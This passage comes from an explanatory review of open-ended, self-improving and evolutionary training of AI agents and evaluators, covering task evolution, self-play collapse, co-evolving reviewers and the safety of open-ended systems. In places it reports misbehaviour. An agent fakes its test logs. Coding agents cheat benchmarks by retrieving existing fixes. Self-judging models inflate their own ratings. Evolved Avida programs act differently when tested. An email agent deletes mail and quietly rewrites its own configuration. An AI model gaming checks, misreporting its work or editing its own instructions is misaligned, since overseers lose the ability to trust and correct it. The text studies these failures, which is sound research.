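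Basing tasks on an agent's failures may not be the best approach. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) evolved tasks for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal, without observing the agents. For each of 500 starting environments, a language model lists the situations and skills that a solution would involve, then adds steps or substitutes a less common situation or skill. The system keeps a new environment only if a reference solution passes its tests, doing nothing fails them, and the environment meets other quality standards. Repeating this produces up to 15 generations of increasing difficulty. The agent moves on to a harder environment once it succeeds in more than six of eight attempts.

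Fan and colleagues compared this with coevolution, in which a list of the agent's weaknesses guided the new environments, and with merging several hard environments into one. Claude Opus 5 wrote the environments in all three cases, and the number of environments was the same. The table gives the highest score each agent reached on Terminal-Bench 2.1 during 200 training steps:

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
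|---|---|---|
| Environment evolution | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| Coevolution | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Merged environments | 60.0% | 52.8% |

Environment evolution improved the two agents by 14.4 and 18.0 points. This is the reverse of the result in Avida, where hosts became more complex with parasites that could respond to them than with a replayed sequence of parasites. Fan and colleagues argue that an agent's failures reveal weaknesses only in situations it has already met, and become rare as it improves. Their method also keeps one benefit of coevolution, because the timing of harder environments depends on the agent's progress. The coevolution in this test updated the list of weaknesses only every 50 steps, so a version that updates more often might do better.

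*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks fixed and changes the help an agent gets during training. Suppose an agent guesses two airport codes and is told only that no route exists. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives this attempt a reward of 0 and doesn't record what went wrong. *SEAL* uses fixed rules to classify the mistake at each step, such as making an unnecessary tool call or making no tool call. The most frequent mistakes determine which hints the agent sees in the next round. Training also gives more weight to attempts with clear, repairable mistakes.

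Qwen2.5-7B trained with SEAL solved 161 of 400 tool-use tasks (40.25%) without hints at test time, compared with 123 (30.75%) after ordinary reinforcement learning. SEAL also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with two other models. Each result comes from one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference. Hu and colleagues call this coevolution, but SEAL's tasks are fixed, so it can't supply harder ones once the agent has mastered them.

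### Why the gains flatten

Systems that make their own tasks tend to improve for a few rounds and then get worse. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model peaked in the third round, and the 0.6-billion-parameter one in the first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six methods, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for 15 rounds each. With all six, performance rose, levelled off and then declined. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that also process images, reports continued improvement, with the average score rising from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. But five rounds may be too few to see a decline, since in one of the 15-round runs it began only in round nine.

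The share of wrong labels does not explain when a model starts to decline, though wrong labels may contribute to the decline. Huang and colleagues' smallest model started to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while their largest was still improving at 49%.

Many of R-Zero's questions have no correct answer. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to check them for missing conditions, contradictions and ambiguity. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and R-Zero's filter lowered it further, to 28%. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove faulty questions because answers to them would disagree. But the filter can't distinguish an ambiguous question that gets two answers equally often from a question of ideal difficulty.

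To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other, with as little change in difficulty as possible. The model averaged 46.5% on mathematics benchmarks after training on the set with invalid questions and 49.9% after training on the repaired set. Invalid questions therefore cause some of the damage.

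The questions also became more alike. Between the first and fifth rounds, the share of questions belonging to the five most common types rose from 17% to 69%. R-Zero's penalty for repetition did not detect this because it compares wording, and it split the most common type into 22 groups.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, addresses both problems. It first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol has labelled. It then withholds the reward for a question if a frozen copy of the base model finds a question of the same type among eight others from the batch. A question passes this check with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ if 10% of the batch shares its type, and $0.7^8 \approx 0.06$ if 30% does.

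After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.9%, compared with 46.2% for the base model and 34.6% for R-Zero. Without the validity check, performance eventually collapsed. Without the novelty check, performance declined more slowly and stayed above the base model, so invalid questions seem to be the more serious problem. Stricter novelty control made the questions more varied but lowered the scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar question types.

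R-Quest prevented the collapse, but its score did not grow steadily. The score was already above 49.1% after the first round, and the next nine rounds added less than 3 points.

Another explanation is that training only sharpens abilities the model already has. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts before training and in all eight afterwards. It has become more reliable, but it could already solve the problem. New ability should show up as problems that it previously failed in every attempt. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a model eight attempts at each of 500 problems at several points in training:

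| Round | Success on a single attempt | At least one success in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Pure sharpening would raise the first column and leave the second unchanged. Here both rose slightly up to the peak and then fell. In the later rounds, the model lost the ability to find some solutions. It is unclear how much of the early gain was sharpening, because the table starts after the second round and eight attempts can miss a rare ability.

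The base model's knowledge may set a ceiling too. Absolute Zero improved code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. In R-Zero, larger models began to decline later than smaller ones. Both results fit a ceiling, but larger models also learn more effectively, so comparing sizes cannot isolate the effect of knowledge.

### New material from outside

Adding outside data is a more direct test. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted those of the next round. A difference near zero meant that the rounds had stopped adding anything new. In all six methods, this happened one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Switching to selected outside problems at that point raised the average mathematics score from 53.6% to 55.7%. The model could therefore still learn,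 but it was no longer learning much from its own questions.

A little human data can also help from the start. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a version of R-Zero that shows the Challenger a few human-written problems and mixes human and synthetic tasks of medium difficulty. A related system, SPICE, bases its questions on documents from a large collection, which keeps supplying new subjects and facts. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information and reports that they match or exceed strong agents trained on human questions.

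Models that draw on outside material still need reliable scoring. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research finding that self-play tends to collapse if either the filter on training data or the link between reward and reality fails. Creative writing and open-ended advice have nothing like Python to provide that link. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a proposer in such areas can't calculate a success rate, so its tasks may swing between trivial and too difficult.

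## Evaluators that improve with the agents they score

No program can check whether a scientific paper deserves publication. Even when a good test exists, a strong agent may eventually pass every part of it, and the test then no longer shows which of two versions is better. Agents can also learn to pass a test without doing the work, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did by faking its test logs.

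In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) measured such shortcuts in agents that fix bugs in real software projects. In 4.3% of attempts the agent retrieved an existing solution, and these attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, versus 60% for all attempts. The team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how agents reached their answers. Across three benchmarks, the share of problems solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, so evaluators must change with them.

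### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained a judge alongside a producer in 2014, in what they called a generative adversarial network. One neural network, the generator $G$, turns random numbers $z$ into images. Another, the discriminator $D$, sees both real images $x$ and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. The discriminator learns to increase the following quantity, and the generator learns to reduce it:

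$$\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

If the discriminator gives a fake a probability of 0.1, the second term is $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$. If the generator improves until its fakes get 0.5, the term falls to $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$.

These networks produced much more realistic images than earlier methods, but they often suffered from mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of output. For example, a generator meant to draw all ten digits may end up drawing only 1s because its 1s fool the discriminator most often. The discriminator eventually learns to rate 1s as likely fakes, but the generator can then switch to 7s and later back to 1s. The same cycling occurs in other kinds of competitive coevolution, and here it can continue even while each image looks convincing.

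The discriminator has real images to learn from, but an evaluator of research papers or long proofs may have no examples of what the agent should produce.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) describes a system that evolves agents and their evaluators together. The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours productive lineages. It keeps an archive of code workspaces, each containing agents that do the task, evaluators that score their work, and a meta-agent that edits the workspace. For example, a workspace might contain a paper writer and a paper reviewer.

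The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator. This evaluator scores every agent's work until the epoch ends, so all agents face the same standard.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agents write new evaluators. The system tests these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with objective or human labels, such as papers that people accepted or rejected. The meta-agents never see the results that decide which evaluator wins.
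3. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the challengers with the frozen evaluator. The one with the best anchor score takes over, and a tie keeps the old one.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. The agents and their work remain.

Suppose a coding agent has passed the tests on 8 of 10 tasks, and a reviewer has approved 9 of its 10 solutions. When a new reviewer takes over, the search keeps the test results but erases the approvals. The new reviewer scores the old solutions only if the search returns to that agent. Each checkpoint comes at twice as many evaluations as the last, so epochs get longer, which limits the amount of rescoring. In a version without erasure, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents because the old scores outweighed the new ones.

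An evaluator tested on only a few examples could get a high anchor score by luck. The system therefore ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$, where $S$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts. An evaluator that is right 9 times out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one that is right 85 times out of 100 gets about 0.78 and ranks higher.

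The estimates can still be wrong. If $Q(e)$ is the true anchor score of evaluator $e$ and no estimate is off by more than $\eta$, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

If each estimated score is off by at most 0.02, a new evaluator can be at most 0.04 worse than the one it replaces. The bound contains $2\eta$ because the error can lower the old evaluator's estimate and raise the new one's. For example, an old evaluator with a true score of 0.80 might get an estimate of 0.78, while a new one with a true score of 0.77 gets 0.79. The new evaluator then replaces the old one even though it is 0.03 worse.

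This guarantee applies to each replacement separately, so eleven replacements could in principle lose a total of 0.44, though only if the errors favoured the wrong evaluator every time. It also covers only accuracy on the anchor, so an evaluator could improve there while getting worse at judging the work that the agents produce.

### Results

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel search that keeps its evaluators fixed. The best agents from each search scored as follows on held-out tests:

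| Task | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% | Software tests |
| Polyglot (shorter programming tasks) | 69.9% | 71.7% | Software tests |
| Writing research papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four language-model reviewers |
| Writing Olympiad proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three language-model graders |
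| Teaching a simulated robot to jump | 0.306 m | 0.365 m | Height in the simulator |

Software tests determined the programming scores, but the differences are small. The two agents solved 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks on DeepSWE, and 119 and 116 of the 166 on Polyglot. Each agent came from a single search, so chance could explain either gap. However, the DeepSWE lead persisted when the team gave both agents more time to reason. The scores were 85.7% against 78.6% with medium effort and 85.7% against 82.1% with high effort.

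It is also unclear how much the improving reviewer contributed on DeepSWE. The system replaced the reviewer three times before it created the winning coding agent. But every reviewer except the run's last one approved more than 80% of the failing solutions, so its verdicts gave the search very little information. The coding agent may have benefited in another way. 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that both roles used or changed both roles, so a change meant to improve the reviewer could also improve the coding agent.

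The largest gain was in paper writing, where models reviewed the papers and no person read them. All four reviewers accepted more papers from the new writer, though their acceptance rates ranged from 5% to 86%. One reviewer came from the same search as the writer, but without it the average acceptance rate still rose from 25.7% to 43.7%. The best writer took about five times as many search tokens as the baseline, but another writer from the same run reached 38.8% with nearly the same number as the baseline. Longer search therefore doesn't fully explain the gain, which could reflect either better papers or papers better suited to model reviewers.

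Proof grading is easier to check because the anchor contains grades from people. The evolved grader was more accurate than the best grader from the fixed-evaluator search, and finding it cost a third as much. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, reports a 9% improvement in accuracy for an earlier version of the work. The initial grader had only a one-line instruction. The evolved one lists the steps a proof needs, checks whether the student has proved them, and gives 6 points out of 7 for a minor gap but only 1 for substantial partial progress.

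The gain in the proofs themselves is smaller. When Iacob and colleagues scored the proofs without the grader from their own search, the evolved prover averaged 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the baseline and 4.08 for a human-designed system for Olympiad problems. Even with all three graders, 55.0% of the human-designed system's proofs earned full marks, compared with 48.3% of the evolved prover's.

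The robot experiment changed the training tasks instead of the evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions that taught a four-legged robot to walk, and the system later added obstacles of increasing width. The team then asked the best agents to write rewards for jumping, a task they had never practised. All five searches with obstacles produced at least one jumping robot, compared with three of the five without obstacles. This result supports changing the goal during a search, but it is not evidence about learned evaluators.

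### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to a question, scores them, and is then trained to favor the answers it scored highly. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Meta's Llama 2 70B this way for three rounds. The model got better at following instructions and at judging answers, and it beat an early version of GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard.

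The leaderboard also used a language model as its judge, and the ratings such a judge gives can rise without any improvement in the work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model repeatedly edited essays in response to ratings from a second model. The ratings rose, but people judged that the essays had stayed the same or become worse. This happened without any training, and its severity depended partly on how much context the writer and judge shared.

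*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the drift on school mathematics problems, where every answer is clearly right or wrong. A small Qwen model answered questions, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgements. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

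The gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If $a$ is accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a.$$

The gap reached 0.74, out of a possible 0.8 at an accuracy of about 0.2. Zhou deliberately stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept accuracy low. When the model was allowed to reason, accuracy was about 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where a designer most wants it to improve.

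Adding more judges did not solve this problem. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree before an answer was accepted. Training against the panel made the problem worse, and a larger model not used in training then accepted the wrong answers too. The models apparently tend to accept the same kinds of wrong answer.

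The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, down from 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. But this method works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming experiment, it made the weakest judge less reliable because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Using the method as the training reward also did not make the model better at mathematics.

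Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. *RLSR* (2025) reports that self-judging worked nearly as well as formal checking on arithmetic puzzles and integrals. A model can check an integral by differentiating the answer and comparing the result with the original function, but it has no similar shortcut for checking a research report.

### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for models judging their own work on research tasks. One model does the work, judges it and tries to improve how it is done. The model first writes a workflow that divides a task among several copies of the model and specifies what each must report back. It runs the workflow, compares the result with the best so far and revises the workflow. After several revisions, it runs the best workflow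 18 times, ranks the results and trains on the records of the highest-ranked attempts. The improved model then repeats the process in all three roles.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles with Qwen3.6-27B on eight research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. They measured progress with two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but did not use their verdicts in training. On three new tasks, the model beat its original version in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Its agreement with the stronger models' judgements also rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%, although it had trained only on doing the tasks.

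This is the opposite of the drift Zhou found, possibly because Lee's model judged whole folders of code and results, which give it more to check than a short answer does. But the measurement relies on other language models, and Zhou's experiment shows that models from different developers can share blind spots. Two cycles may also be too few for a slow drift to appear. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where programs check the results, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, which is within the normal variation between runs. On a scientific programming benchmark, it rose from 28.7% to 31.8%.

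### What an anchor covers

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much outside feedback helps. Its agents carry out office work in business applications, and its evaluator inspects the results directly, for example by reading spreadsheet cells. The agents and the evaluator both revise their instructions during each task without access to the official score. On 600 tasks, the original model succeeded 22.3% of the time. The full method reached 37.0%, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator could not change. A version of the Red Queen Gödel Machine without its labelled anchor reached 33.7%. A different search with access to the official scores reached 42.6%.

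An evaluator can therefore improve a little without labels if it can gather evidence, but access to the real score seems to help considerably more. The comparison isn't exact, because the search with official scores received feedback on the same tasks used in the test, and the searches differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues also had to adapt the Red Queen Gödel Machine to work within a single task, so its lower score doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor.

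Labels can be useful even when they do not guide each update. In *DUET*, Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) update an agent and its grader in alternate rounds without labels, then use a small labelled set to choose the best version of each. They report similar performance when they skip this selection and train for a fixed number of rounds. Labels may therefore matter less in short runs, where the grader has had little time to drift.

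An anchor can only test an evaluator on the examples it contains. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 software projects agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those projects, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. The 2η bound would not have revealed this drop, because it covers only the examples in the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even a good anchor confines evaluators to the distinctions its labels make. Human decisions on papers can teach a reviewer to predict those decisions, including their mistakes, but they contain no examples of the new weaknesses that an evolving writer may develop.

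### Adversarial examples

Iacob and colleagues try to cover those new weaknesses with an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the generated papers that the old one had accepted, and later reviewers score higher if they reject them. The combined score is

$$Q_P = \tfrac12 p_+ + \tfrac14 p_- + \tfrac14 r_P,$$

where $p_+$ is the share of good anchor papers the reviewer accepts, $p_-$ the share of bad ones it rejects and $r_P$ the share of the pool it rejects. Suppose one reviewer scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on these, and another 0.8, 0.85 and 0.6. The second wins by 0.76 to 0.70, although it is less accurate on the papers with human labels.

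Something similar happened in the experiment. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted generated papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The reviewer that evolved with the pool accepted both at about the same rate, around 30%. However, its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. The test set was half good papers and half bad, so these figures imply that it had mainly become stricter on human papers, accepting 31 of the 50 good ones instead of 38 and 1 of the 50 bad ones instead of 4.

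Equal acceptance rates do not show that the reviewer judges generated papers correctly, because the two groups may differ in quality. Every paper in the pool also counts as bad, so if the old reviewer had accepted a good one, the new reviewer gains by rejecting it.

There are signs of better judgement on DeepSWE, which also used a pool. The last reviewer accepted 19% of failing solutions, compared with 85% for its predecessors on the same solutions. It also accepted fewer correct ones, 47% instead of 89%. The average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on failing ones rose from 52% to 64%, so it was better at telling them apart as well as stricter. But this reviewer could also apply each change to a copy of the code before judging it, and the team did not test it without the pool.

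The team tested proof graders with and without a pool on 548 proofs that people had graded. The grader agreed with the human grades 67.3% of the time with the pool and 58.8% without it. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial examples can make a judge more accurate, but it is weak because the proofs covered only 20 problems and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. A search with a fixed evaluator and no pool also produced a grader with 65.7% agreement.

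## Where the comparison with evolution holds and where it fails

A population of programs can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Training still differs from biological evolution in where variation comes from, how parents pass on their traits, how large the population is and what makes a type succeed, none of which the conditions specify.

### Blind and informed variation

Gradient descent and language models, unlike biological mutation, produce changes that are likely to help. Hughes and colleagues recommend language models as mutation operators because they have learned from so much human knowledge. That knowledge also limits the changes a model can produce. COvolve's environments, for example, were simpler when a weaker model wrote them.

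Random changes nevertheless work better on large networks than most researchers expected. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights without calculating any gradients. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the model and add small random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to all the weights of each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task and convert the score to $Z_n$, the number of standard deviations above or below the average.
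3. Move the original weights $\theta$ by the average of the noise, weighted by the scores:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the noise changes one weight by +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1 in four copies, and only the first two solve the task. Their $Z$ scores are +1 and the other two are −1, so the weight moves by $\alpha(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.75\alpha$.

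Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights, so billions of weights seemed out of reach. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number using given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. The table shows accuracy for four of the seven models:

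| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning method | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies also beat reinforcement learning on the other three models, even though the team tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run and used the same settings for every evolution strategies run. But the test covered only one kind of puzzle, and all the models had already been pretrained with gradient descent. Thirty random directions are probably enough only because pretraining leaves a model close to many good solutions. The method is only loosely evolutionary, since no copy survives and each round blends all of them into one new parent.

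### Inheritance of what was learned

Copies of a network start with everything it has learned, whereas a woman who learns French does not pass it on to her children through her genes. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and *Instrumental succession* applies the term to pretraining because expressions that people often use become built into the model.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. In Darwinian evolution, the best-adapted lineage spreads only by reproducing faster, which can take a long time if it starts out rare. In an invented example, a lineage that starts as one in a million of the population and reproduces 10% faster than the rest needs about 145 generations to reach half. Lamarckian evolution is faster because other lineages can learn the same improvement and pass it on. Agent-directed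 evolution, in which the system also generates and selects its own variants, is faster still if learning works well enough. When the objective is mistaken, faster adaptation does not correct it, and the system sooner reaches the behaviour that objective favours.

Direct copying can also reduce variety. A beneficial mutation takes many generations to spread through a population of bacteria, whereas a designer can replace every agent with the current best in one step. This is one reason populations of agents need archives or separate islands to stay varied.

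### Populations and time

Evolution made up for blind variation with enormous numbers. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation nervous systems had performed since the first neurons, as part of a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Epoch AI explains that Cotra assumed an average of $10^{21}$ ancestors alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm. Together they performed about $10^{25}$ operations per second for $10^{16}$ seconds:

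$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}.$$

Cotra's figure is about 40 quadrillion times the $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations it took to train PaLM, Google's large language model from 2022. Cotra gave only 10% weight to the hypothesis that transformative AI would need that much computation.

*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes an earlier estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom of the computing power needed to rerun a billion years of neural evolution in one year. They estimated between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, or roughly $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ in total. Even that might not be enough, because a single run could fail to produce intelligence. Our own existence is little evidence of the odds, since every intelligent species lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rarely that happens.

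Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that living things have performed $10^{50}$ to $10^{52}$ operations, counting each chemical bond formed or broken as one operation. They contrast this with the $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ bits of data used to train language models, and suggest that it may be too soon to expect AI to match the efficiency and sophistication of natural intelligence. The comparison is weak because operations and data are different quantities, and because most of those chemical reactions only kept cells alive.

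All these figures are for repeating evolution from the beginning, which developers of language models don't have to do. Their models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. The estimates matter more for artificial worlds like Tierra and Geb, which begin with very simple organisms and have a tiny fraction of nature's resources.

### Selection with and without a goal

Evolution works without an evaluator, because organisms that leave descendants persist whether or not anyone finds them useful. A trainer, however, wants something in particular, such as correct proofs or safe driving.

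*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what the designer wants (the ideal objective), what the algorithm rewards (the explicit incentives) and what the agents pursue (the agent incentives). It applies this distinction to biological evolution by imagining that evolution's purpose was to produce beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet intelligence evolved. The agents, here people, pursue food and sex, which used to lead to survival and reproduction. But people now use birth control, and in rich countries obesity kills more people than starvation.

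In ordinary training, the explicit incentive usually translates the ideal objective directly. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, it is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy. The guess can easily be wrong, and the search could keep producing new creatures forever without producing one that can do useful work.

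Most training systems that borrow from evolution therefore keep some control over selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a future in which programs design their own descendants but people decide which ones get computing resources. This resembles breeding more than natural selection.

### Whether superhuman AI needs open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is necessary for any artificial superhuman intelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms every person at a wide range of tasks. Such a system would have to make discoveries not in its training data. A model could in principle learn how to discover things from a dataset, but people seldom record how ideas and inventions develop. The system should therefore learn as scientists do, by proposing explanations, testing them and building on the results. In 2024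 they expected progress from scaling up training on passively collected data to "soon plateau".

Others had reached similar conclusions. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune proposed algorithms that would produce general AI by generating their own network designs, learning methods and training environments. David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, because there is a limit to what they can learn from human data.

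Since then, models pretrained on human text and further trained on tasks with checkable answers have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), though mathematicians dispute the credit for the method. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach but said Anthropic's model Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

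These results are consistent with the prediction about passive data, because reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, much as Silver and Sutton recommend. But they count against the stronger claim that superhuman achievements require a system that keeps finding its own problems. People had posed both problems long before, and a computer could check the proofs.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. By "open-ended" they mean tasks with no clear right answer, rather than processes that keep producing novelty. The gap still matters to this dispute because Hughes and colleagues' superhuman system would need to handle both kinds of task.

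Their definition of open-endedness also requires that people can learn from the results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which no mathematician could read in full, and a 76,000-line version followed within days. A stream of correct proofs that nobody understood would be novel to mathematicians but not open-ended for them.

Research on self-improving systems is also inconclusive. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. It found no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Open-endedness therefore looks unnecessary for superhuman results on problems that people can state and computers can check. It may still be necessary for choosing worthwhile problems or for work that no program can check,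 but existing open-ended systems have shown little success at either.

### Unwanted traits

Selection favours whatever persists or scores well, including traits the designer never wanted. Parasites evolved in Tierra, for example, although nobody had designed them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such surprises. In one, evolution was used to repair a faulty sorting program, and the resulting program returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, and one won by placing its pieces so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed trying to represent the enlarged board.

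The most worrying case comes from Avida, where Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the software measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and not copy themselves during the test. When Ofria made the inputs match those of the main environment, the programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time. A program that used them half the time had an even chance of passing. The programs had no understanding of testing, but selection favoured those that behaved differently during a test.

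In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher warned that "evolvable AI", meaning systems that undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon appear. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that whenever control over reproduction is imperfect, selection most strongly favors traits that escape it, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. An evolving system could do harm without being smarter than people, since even the simple rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

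Evolutionary methods differ in how prone they are to exploiting their score. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded language models for concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, whereas evolution strategies did not. They think this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many slightly different models, which is harder to raise with a trick that works in only one of them. A trick that still worked after small changes to the weights could still raise the average and spread.

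### Predicting what comes next

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that open-ended systems are inherently hard to certify as safe. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, such a system will always go on to produce an artifact that is less predictable to an observer who has stopped learning. Testing the system today may therefore reveal little about the safety of what it produces next year.

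The danger of an unpredictable system depends on what it can produce and what it can act on. A Go program may play strange moves, but it can only play Go. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system for scientific discovery that eventually finds a way to make a dangerous biological agent. The definition of open-endedness offers some reassurance, because it requires the system to remain learnable. Hughes and colleagues point out that if people can no longer understand a system's products well enough to supervise it, it has stopped being open-ended for them. But an observer may need a long time to understand a new product, and it can cause harm before then.

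Sheth and colleagues also describe two incidents with OpenClaw, an agent that works with a person's email and files. In one, it began deleting a user's emails because it had lost an earlier instruction to ask first. In the other, it scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The first incident was a memory failure unrelated to evolution. The second is closer to evolution because later sessions inherited the changes, but there was no population of variants for selection to act on.

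### Domesticated and feral AI

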